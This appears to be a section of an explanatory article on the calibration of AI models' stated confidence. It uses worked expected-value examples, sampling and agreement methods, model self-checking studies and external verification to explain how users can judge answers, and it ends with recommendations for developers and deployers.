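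### What misplaced confidence costs

Suppose that acting on an answer gains 1 if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. For a small business following tax advice, that might mean saving $1,000 or paying a $4,000 penalty. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected gain is

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

If a user gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 4 by acting on a wrong one, acting is worthwhile only when the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. A test that penalizes wrong guesses works the same way, except that here the loss depends on the user's situation. At a stated confidence of 90%, the expected gain is 0.5 per decision. If such answers are right only 50% of the time, the user instead loses an average of 1.5 per decision. Over 100 such decisions, the user expects to gain 50 but loses 150 on average.

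A much smaller gap between confidence and accuracy can also turn an expected gain into a loss. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested had an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. At these stakes, someone who acted on every answer would expect to gain 0.40 per answer but lose 0.05 on average.

Overconfidence also makes checking look less worthwhile. Suppose acting on a correct answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses 4, and a perfect check costs $k$. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, a user who checks it and acts only if it passes gains $p-k$ on average. A user who believes $p$ is 90% expects to gain 0.5 without checking, so they would pay at most 0.4 for the check and would turn down one that costs 0.45. But if $p$ is really 50%, acting unchecked loses 1.5 on average, while paying 0.45 for the check would have gained 0.05.

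### Asking again

Repeating the question in fresh conversations requires no expertise. It works well when a model's wrong answers differ and badly when they are the same. Suppose that 40% of independent runs give the right answer and the other 60% all give the same wrong one. The chance that the wrong answer wins a majority of 25 runs is

$$\sum_{j=13}^{25}\binom{25}{j}\,0.6^{j}\,0.4^{25-j} \approx 0.85$$

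If the wrong runs are instead split evenly among three answers, the most common answer is right about 80% of the time.

| | One shared wrong answer | Three wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single run is right | 40% | 40% |
| The most common of 25 answers is right | 15% | 80% |

Repeating a question removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next, as in the ensembling experiment with o4-mini. The user doesn't know in advance whether the model's errors will vary or repeat.

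The vote count can still be useful when the winning answer is wrong. If the wrong runs all give the same answer, the vote is typically 15 to 10, which is a clear warning. In that case, a user who acts only when at least 20 of the 25 runs agree would act on the wrong answer about 3% of the time. But if the model makes the same mistake in 95% of its runs, at least 20 of the 25 will almost always agree on the wrong answer.

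Few people will ask a question 25 times, and they may not need to. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. They combined agreement between runs with stated confidence:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of runs that agree}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{mean confidence of those runs})$$

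If two runs give the same answer at 90% confidence, the score is 0.95. If they give different answers at the same confidence, the method picks one at random and the score is 0.70. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Method | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
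| Agreement, 8 runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two runs with both signals did better than eight runs with either one alone. The gain varies by subject, though. For law questions, the combined score from two runs reached only 0.654. The models tested had at most about 30 billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. Stated confidence would add less for a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, where it hardly varies.

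The score also isn't a probability. Del and colleagues measured only how well it ranks answers, so a user can't compare a score of 0.95 with the 80% threshold. The user can still use the scores to decide which of several answers to check first.

### Asking a model to check the answer

Mei and colleagues tested whether a fresh session could judge an answer better than the session that wrote it. The fresh session received the question and the first session's reasoning and answer, then gave a new confidence but couldn't change the answer. The researchers used a neutral prompt, one that asked for flaws, and one that asked for flaws and hid the original confidence.

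In one example, o3-mini assigned 75% confidence to its answer that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a piece from Richard Serra in 1961; the correct year was 1969. A fresh session flagged the reasoning's reliance on biographical guesses and gave the answer only a 20% chance of being correct. Prompts to find flaws improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA's hard factual questions. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled.

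Lowering an overconfident model's confidence across the board improves its calibration, even if the new session finds no real mistake. On one chemistry question, o3-mini chose a wrong answer with 95% confidence. When prompted to look for flaws, it lowered its confidence to 75%, but it mainly criticized the lack of detail and still called the wrong answer plausible. Mei and colleagues report calibration error for this test, but they don't report whether confidence fell more on wrong answers than on right ones.

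Del and colleagues tested how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, and found that having a model check the reasoning trace helped little. In mathematics, the best checking prompt had an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.732 for asking the model to state its confidence along with its answer. Running the model twice and combining its stated confidence with whether the two answers agreed helped much more. Users of closed models also often have only a summary of the reasoning to give the checker.

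A different model can make the same mistake, even if it seems a more independent checker. On that chemistry question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both chose option A, with 90% and 95% confidence, but the answer key gave D. Both had ruled out D by arguing that "hexahydro" in the starting compound's name must also appear in the product's. A user who consulted both models would have taken their agreement as confirmation. When Claude checked its own answer, it reported 95% confidence with all three prompts.

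Models from different companies train on much of the same text, including its popular misconceptions and shortcuts. Developers also train some models on the output of others. For example, one of the three models Del and colleagues used was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Reading the original argument may also persuade a checker. In the study by Park and colleagues, both models and people looking for planted errors missed omissions much more often than contradictions.

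A second opinion helps less when both sources tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are right on 49% of questions and both give the same wrong answer on 3%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. Now suppose they give the same wrong answer on 15% of questions and never give two different wrong answers. Both are then right on 55%, so when they agree, they are right only 79% of the time, just below the 80% needed to act in the earlier example.

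### Checks that don't rely on confidence

A user who can't solve a problem can sometimes still check the answer. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the result is easy. For other questions, a source, a test or a proof checker can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

| Check | Questions it suits | What can still go wrong |
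|---|---|---|
| Reading a source | Dates, laws, published findings | The source is wrong or doesn't support the claim |
| Running tests | Programs, calculations, designs | The tests miss the case that fails |
| Machine-checked proof | Mathematics that someone can state formally | The formal statement differs from the user's question |

Web search works best when the answer already exists in print. In the climate task of Lacombe and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash with search reached 88.3% accuracy, only one point below the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice between them hardly mattered once both could search. When the exact answer isn't in print, search can make the response worse, as it did for several models asked to estimate population statistics. A link doesn't prove that the page supports the claim, so the user also has to open the source to check.

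Tests can reveal an error but seldom prove that none remains. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will all pass about 37% of the time. A machine-checked proof is much stronger evidence than passing tests, because the checker verifies every step. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem matches the original question, which may require an expert.

Some conclusions can't be checked when the user has to decide. Nobody can look up whether a company will still exist in ten years. A patient who chooses one treatment may never learn what another would have done. Historians can check the dates and documents behind an account of why an empire fell, but they can't run a test that settles the cause. Moral questions may have no agreed answer. A user can still check the facts behind such an answer, but the closest substitute for checking the conclusion is the model's record on similar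 questions that people have since settled.

### What users need from developers and deployers

Before they read the answer, users can decide how sure they need to be, so that its tone doesn't influence that decision. They can ask the question in two new conversations, ask how confident the model is each time, and request the strongest argument against the answer. If doubt remains, they can choose a step that is easy to reverse. They should also keep using relevant facts that the model doesn't have, since participants in the hiring experiment relied less on such facts after reading the AI's reasoning.

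Users who can't check a model's answers can't realistically measure its calibration either. Even if a user learned that nine of ten answers given with 90% confidence were right, a model that is right only 70% of the time would get at least nine of ten right about 15% of the time. A reliable estimate requires hundreds of questions with known answers, which these users don't have.

Developers can run those tests, but a single overall result isn't enough. A model can be calibrated overall and still be badly overconfident on hard questions, so a user who asks only hard questions could end up worse off by acting on its stated confidence.

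Developers should therefore publish accuracy at each confidence level separately for easy and hard questions and for different subjects. They have to label difficulty by something people can see before they know the answer, such as the level of the course a question comes from. If "hard" just means the model got the question wrong, the figures will have the same selection problem as Humanity's Last Exam and won't help anyone judge a new question. Developers should also state the model version, the prompt and the reasoning budget, because each can change the result.

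Deployers, the companies that build a model into a product such as a legal research tool, often know more about their users' questions than the model's developer does. They can test the model on past cases with known answers, adjust the displayed confidence to match its accuracy on those cases, and repeat the test when they change the model. They can also run each question twice and tell the user when the answers differ. If the developer gives them access to token probabilities, they can match the wording of an answer to the model's internal confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did. If too few similar cases have known answers to test the model, the product should label its confidence figure as untested or leave it out.
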